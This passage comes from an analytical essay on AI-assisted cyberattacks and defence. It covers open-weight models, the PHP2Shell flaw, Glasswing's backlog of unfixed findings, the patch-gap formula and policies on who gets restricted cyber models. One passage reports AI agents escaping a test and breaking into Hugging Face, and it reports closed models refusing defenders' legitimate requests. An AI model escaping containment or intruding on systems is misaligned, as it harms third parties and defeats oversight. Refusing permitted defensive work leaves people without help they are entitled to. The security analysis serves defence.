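In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. Uren took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep AI's hacking abilities from malicious people. The incidents since then support the warning about scale. Gambit's August case had seven victims, its September case had 25, and the Cairn attacks that followed had more than 100. However, three cases are too few to establish a trend.

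*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database that covers a longer period, lists 80 reported attacks from 2025 in which attackers used or probably used AI, and 177 from 2026 up to 17 November. At that rate, the total for 2026 would be about 200, two and a half times that of 2025. AI also carried out at least part of the attack itself more often, in 13 of the 80 cases from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026. In the rest, it only assisted a person.

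These figures count published reports, and part of the increase must come from journalists and security companies looking harder for AI. Only about one case in five has reports from two or more independent publishers. The database also includes frauds in which criminals faked someone's voice or face, and these have little to do with the ability to hack.

The model is unidentified in 170 of the 289 cases since 2023, which is the biggest gap in the evidence on open-weight models. Even when the model is identified, it may be unclear whether the attacker downloaded the weights or used the developer's own service. The record therefore supports the claim that attackers are using AI more, but not that they are doing so because open-weight models became good enough.

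### Explanations for the limited harm

If open-weight models have not yet crossed the threshold for an attack, that alone would explain why there have not been more attacks. PHP2Shell fits this explanation well. When PHP published its patch, attackers had been able to download GLM-5.3 for nearly eight weeks. They could read the fix in public code, and they had more possible targets than they could use. If an attacker of ordinary skill could have got a reliable exploit from GLM-5.3 in a few days, we would expect someone to have been breaking into thousands of servers. Instead, Sanabria wrote on 26 October that none of the public exploits appeared to work. The security companies Calif and Trail of Bits had working exploits but kept them private.

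A skilled attacker with a good harness might still have exploited PHP2Shell using GLM-5.3, and nobody appears to have published a test. The explanation also fails for easier attacks, because open models could exploit many published web flaws long before October. Something else must have limited the harm from those attacks.

Defenders may also have patched in time. Whittaker (2026) wrote in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the world had "largely averted" a wave of mass website hacks. Many organisations responded fast. Several governments took sites down, and Japanese banks went offline. Sanabria hoped the publicity had got administrators the support they needed to patch their most important systems.

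But patching can't explain why attackers almost never succeeded in the first week against the sensors that GreyNoise had left vulnerable on purpose. At least at the beginning, the difficulty of the exploit must have protected servers more than the patch did. Many servers also had no official patch to install. A count on 20 October found about 884,000 internet-facing machines that reported a PHP version that PHP's developers no longer supported, or 59% of all those that reported a version. Some may have had fixes from other suppliers, but the rest will be in danger if a reliable exploit ever spreads.

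The attacks on ordinary websites caused little known harm relative to the number of victims, and a shortage of something other than capability, such as a way to profit, better explains this. Capability was not the main problem, because the Cairn hacker's agents needed only about 23 hours and almost no instructions for a typical successful break-in. Either the hacker had not found a way to make money from most of the sites, or investigators caught the operation before the worst harm occurred.

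Finally, attackers may be slow to change their methods, or they may be succeeding unnoticed. Criminals who already make a living from stolen passwords have little reason to spend weeks learning to run GLM-5.3. The database's figures suggest that adoption has begun but is far from complete.

Dream's case shows how easily observers can miss a successful attack. On 23 October experts were saying that no PHP2Shell attack had worked, but around the same time an attacker was breaking into firewalls in four countries. Nobody outside the investigation knew for several days. If one skilled group could succeed without public notice during a week when the whole industry was looking for this attack, others could probably do the same with flaws that receive less attention.

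These explanations can each be true of different attacks. For PHP2Shell, the evidence suggests that exploitation was difficult. For mass attacks on websites, it suggests that attackers have trouble turning access into money. For espionage, a lack of visible harm is weak evidence that nothing has happened. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether October had been a real emergency or mass hysteria.

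### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different that researchers could look for.

| Main reason for limited harm | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| The threshold has not been crossed | People of a stated skill fail to build working exploits with the best open model, even with a good harness |
| Attackers lack something else | They can break in but rarely steal or extort much, and attacks rise when criminals start selling unmonitored access to models |
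| Attackers are slow to adopt AI | The same groups gradually switch to open models, with no change in the models' ability |
| Attacks go undetected | Later investigations uncover many intrusions that began in autumn 2026 |
| Defenders patched in time | Attackers often succeed against vulnerable bait but seldom against real organisations |

The first test is the easiest to run. Researchers could give GLM-5.3, the PHP patch and a vulnerable server to people with different levels of experience and see how many produce an exploit within a week. If most succeeded, the October failures would have to come from attackers' choices or their lack of a harness. If nearly all failed, the threshold for this attack had not yet been reached.

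Honeypots could help measure the effect of patching. PHP2Shell is a good case to follow because GreyNoise is already counting successful attacks on its honeypot sensors. If working exploits spread and attackers take over most of the honeypots while few companies report break-ins, patching will explain the difference. The calm in October was mostly luck if companies are broken into at the same rate as the honeypots.

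Detecting a move to private models is harder, because an attacker who runs one leaves no record with a developer. Investigators can still find traces, such as downloaded weights and the software that runs them, on servers that they seize or that attackers leave exposed. If they published which model an attacker used, where it ran and which steps it performed, others could see whether open models were replacing closed ones or mostly bringing in new attackers. If Saxe's argument is right, the attackers with the most to lose from exposure would switch first, but they are also the most likely to remove these traces.

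## What a head start still gives defenders

Restricting Mythos Preview came too late to stop attackers from using open-weight models on the easier published web flaws, but a head start can still protect against attacks that those models cannot yet carry out. A head start also gives defenders time to fix flaws, and a flaw stays fixed on every machine that installs the update, whatever models attackers can download later. Epoch AI's attacks on the most recent Firefox versions, for example, needed an unpublished flaw. GLM-5.3 is still free to download, but Mozilla's October update removed that flaw.

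Each new restricted model can also give defenders a new head start. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI gave a select group of approved customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra. The company trained it to find and confirm exploitable flaws within limits that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had built 166 working exploits with the same harness.

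GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, about 22 points more than GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. So defenders with GPT-6 Cyber can probably study many attacks that no open-weight model can yet carry out.

GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, even though Mozilla had been searching the code with the best available models since February. Anthropic's researchers expect defenders to benefit in the long run, once they have cleared out the old flaws. The Firefox result suggests clearing them out could take several generations of models, because each one finds flaws the last one missed.

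### What Glasswing found and how much was fixed

After one month, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a later Anthropic count of at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July, plus 5,500 from open-source scanning up to October. More than 33,000 of these were high or critical. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because only some partners had answered its survey.

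Anthropic does not appear to have published how many of the flaws in the partners' code have been fixed, or how many users have installed the fixes. The partners control that code and employ people to maintain it, so they may have fixed a large share.

More is known about the open-source projects Anthropic scanned, because it keeps a public ledger of the results. Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, quotes the ledger's figures for May, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the later figures.

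| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Marked as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's analysis, says this looks like "a staggering failure". Comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 flaws is somewhat unfair, because many of the 37,966 are candidates that nobody has checked. The 217 fixes are about 4% of the 5,500 verified flaws. The ledger also omits some fixes. Garrity has counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But even 1,000 fixes would cover less than a fifth of the verified flaws.

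The main obstacle is a shortage of people. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step", and in September fewer than one in ten of its findings had reached a maintainer, according to VulnCheck. Aspen Digital reports that several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. Anthropic's figure of about two weeks to patch a serious flaw presumably leaves out flaws still waiting for a patch.

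In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, an opt-in service for open-source projects. Garrity objects that maintainers must check the results themselves. The maintainers of curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as low-severity flaws, with nine still to assess. Many people have already searched curl for flaws, so projects that have had less scrutiny may get more useful reports.

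Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and other people, including attackers, may find it in the meantime. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. Some may be repeats within Anthropic's own scans, but Garrity had warned that the longer findings wait, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaws.

In July, the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports. It could reduce duplicated work, but Aspen Digital notes that the government has published little about how it will check fixes or decide which are urgent.

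Schneier complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic expects people to trust it about the details. Outsiders can now check part of the open-source record, but not the much larger totals from Glasswing's partners.

### How a fix can help attackers

Finding a flaw in order to fix it is easier for an AI than finding and exploiting it, but Schneier expected this defensive advantage to shrink as more powerful models became public. Publishing a fix also reduces the advantage, because attackers then no longer have to find the flaw themselves.

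Every zero-day that Glasswing's partners find and fix therefore becomes an n-day. Whether users are better off depends on what would have happened without the fix. Let z be the chance that attackers would have found and exploited the flaw by themselves. Let e be the chance that they can build an exploit from the fix, and u the share of machines that still lack the fix when the exploit is ready. Publishing the fix makes a typical machine less likely to face a working exploit if

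e × u < z.

Suppose attackers have a 5% chance of finding a flaw themselves but a 50% chance of building an exploit from the fix. Publishing the fix then reduces the risk only if fewer than 10% of machines are still unpatched when the exploit is ready.

| Software | Still unpatched when the exploit is ready | Risk if the fix is published | Risk if nobody fixes the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that gets the update before attackers can study the fix | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |
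| Browser whose fix is public weeks before the update | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| Industrial controller | 90% | 45% | 5% |

The browser updates itself automatically in the first two cases, but in the second this does not help until the developers release the update. Fast automatic updates leave users better off only if attackers don't have long to study the fix before users receive it.

The formula leaves out how long the danger lasts. The browser users in the second case are at risk for a few weeks and then permanently safe from that flaw, while the controller's owner may be at risk for years.

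The chance that attackers find the flaw themselves will also rise as models improve. If that chance reached 40%, publishing the fix would reduce the risk as long as fewer than 80% of machines were unpatched when the exploit was ready. Leaving a flaw unfixed because few people will install the patch therefore becomes riskier with each new open-weight model.

The danger is greatest for flaws that only a restricted model could have found, because attackers with weaker models had almost no chance of exploiting them until the fix appeared.

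So far, attackers seem to have used few of the flaws that Anthropic found. Garrity knows of attacks on only two of the 442, or about 0.5%. For comparison, attackers had used about 1% of the flaws with 2025 identifiers by the end of that year. But attacks on many of the 442 may come later, and flaws that Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products may not be credited to Anthropic.

Garrity's 442 flaws are also only about 0.5% of those published in 2026 by early November, so Glasswing's publicly credited findings have added little to the supply of n-days. One reason is that maintainers have fixed few of Anthropic's open-source findings. If they fixed the rest quickly, users who update would be safer, but attackers would have thousands more fixes to study.

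### Devices that rarely get updates

This trade-off is worst for industrial controllers, medical equipment and home routers. Many contain open-source software such as Linux. After the software's developers publish a fix, the device's manufacturer has to adapt and test it, and then the owner has to install it. Attackers can read the original fix throughout that time. If the manufacturer no longer supports the device, the owner may never get an update.

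In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) predicted in April that attackers would increasingly exploit known but unpatched flaws, raising the risk of disruption in critical infrastructure. It is unclear how soon attackers will do this to infrastructure devices. Some are hard to reach from the internet, which protects them even if their software has many flaws.

Anthropic included power, water and healthcare operators in Glasswing, but this helps only partly because an operator with a strong model can find a dangerous flaw in a pump controller but usually can't rewrite the manufacturer's software. The operator can use the model to check which machines an intruder could reach, then disconnect or isolate those machines. Manufacturers also need access to the model, since they can fix the flaw for all their customers.

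### Ways to shorten the patch gap

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If every fix went into the next weekly release, each would be public for three and a half days on average before users could install it. That is much shorter than the 19-day median in Anthropic's Firefox sample, but longer than the 12 hours that GLM-5.3's fastest attack on Firefox took.

If developers publish fixes at random times during the week, an attacker who needs 48 hours will finish before the weekly release for 71% of them. An attacker who needs 12 hours will finish in time for 93%. Daily releases would stop the slower attacker, but the faster one would still finish in time for half the fixes. Ament and colleagues therefore think weekly releases may not be fast enough, and want developers to move fixes from test versions to the main release sooner. That would leave less time for testing, and people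 whose computers break after an update may put off the next one.

Ament and colleagues also recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. This could remove the worst part of the patch gap for browsers, because one organisation controls both the code and the updates. Mozilla currently disguises security fixes as ordinary changes, but GLM-5.3 still found them.

Fixes are harder to keep secret for software such as Linux and PHP, which reaches users through many suppliers. Each supplier needs the fix in advance, and any of them can leak it, as happened with PHP2Shell. Keeping a fix private also means fewer people can check it for mistakes. This is a growing concern because fixes written by AI can introduce new flaws, as The Hacker News points out. Secrecy no longer protects users once the update is out, so they still have to install it quickly.

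They also recommend against fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could chain them, because a single set of changes may reveal every stage of an attack. But developers then have to leave at least one flaw unfixed for longer, and it may be hard to tell which flaws can be chained when a release fixes dozens. The measure would also have done little against an attacker like GLM-5.3, which found the missing flaw in its Firefox attacks by itself.

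Memory-safe programming languages such as Rust could prevent many flaws by stopping most code from reading or writing memory it should not touch, a mistake behind many attacks on browsers and operating systems. But rewriting a large program takes years, and the new code can still contain other mistakes. Garrity has seen attackers exploit only two of the flaws Anthropic found, which let them tamper with a website's database queries and forge a login session. A memory-safe language would not by itself have prevented either flaw.

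Hardening exposed systems can help even when no fix exists. An organisation can take unnecessary services off the internet, require more than a password to log in and separate important machines from the rest of the network. These measures would have stopped the FortiGate attacker, who got in by guessing passwords, and they make it harder for an intruder with a new exploit to get far.

AI can do some of this work cheaply. Aspen Digital describes how AISI used frontier models to confirm configuration mistakes in its own cloud systems. For organisations that must choose what to fix first, CISA's June directive ranks flaws partly by whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers are already using the flaw and whether they could automate the attack. This makes more sense than treating every new flaw as equally urgent, especially if AI keeps increasing their number.

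### Who should get the strongest models

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict their best models for hacking to customers they have vetted. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber's hacking ability as Critical on its own risk scale, above the High rating it gave the previous version. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the model's first release because of concerns that it could greatly increase cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

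Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on 50 simulated attack tasks at two of the three levels of its access programme. Customers outside the programme could not get the model to attempt any of them. At the defensive level, the safeguards blocked 46. At the next level, meant for people authorised to test a system by attacking it, the safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards.

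The results show that a developer can give trusted testers nearly all of a model's cyber capabilities while giving other customers very little. But these restrictions also limit defenders. A security team with defensive-level access can analyse flaws but would struggle to use the model for a realistic attack on its own network.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had models refuse their requests. The clearest case came in July, when OpenAI's own AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with closed models, but the safeguards blocked their requests, so they used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

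Saxe wants the strongest models to reach as many defenders as possible, including the companies that build security products, even though some attackers will get access too. He thinks monitoring makes closed models less attractive to attackers. He also says defenders had fixed flaws found with frontier models far faster than attackers had exploited new zero-days. Glasswing's open-source record only partly supports this. Attackers have made little known use of the flaws Anthropic found, but most of those flaws remain unfixed.

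OpenAI has moved some way towards Saxe's position. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a partner programme that lets approved security companies use GPT-5.5 in the products they sell. Small businesses can benefit through these products without employing someone who knows how to use the model, and OpenAI still controls who gets direct access.

Defenders need more than access to models. Aspen Digital also favours equipping defenders over restricting models, but warns that giving out models without people to check the results produces "noise without signal". A maintainer with a backlog would gain little from another thousand unchecked reports. Funding maintainers, or sending them experts with tested fixes, may improve security more than providing another model.

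The best policy may differ between attacks. Developers could relax safeguards on older abilities as open-weight models gain them, while restricting models like GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers.

Uren goes further in his Lawfare column and argues that governments should put less effort into export bans and mandatory guardrails and more into improving security, because everyone will eventually be able to run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He is right that defenders need to prepare for that, and a delay of several months would help if organisations used it to fix their systems.

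Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 tests how short a delay can be and still help defenders. In the two weeks before it released the weights, the company gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments. Baptista and Chen quote a view that this showed Chinese developers' management of such risks "becoming more sophisticated". However, the model's safeguards proved easy to bypass.

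Two weeks was also too short to protect many users. If a partner reported a serious flaw on the first day and the maintainers took Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch it, the patch would have come out around the day Z.ai released the weights. Aspen Digital puts the median time to fully fix a flaw in CISA's catalogue at 43 days, so many organisations would have needed at least another month.

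Z.ai argued for releasing the model by saying that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. Z.ai benefits from this argument, but these defenders do need such tools. Most open-source projects and small companies are not in Glasswing, and Hugging Face's experience shows that a defender may need a model whose safeguards no one else controls.

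Z.ai could have met some of this need without releasing the weights. traeai reports that Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, alongside the model. Developers of open-source software could use such a service with little loss of privacy, because their code is already public. A company that cannot send its code to Z.ai would still need the weights or a private arrangement with a closed-model developer.
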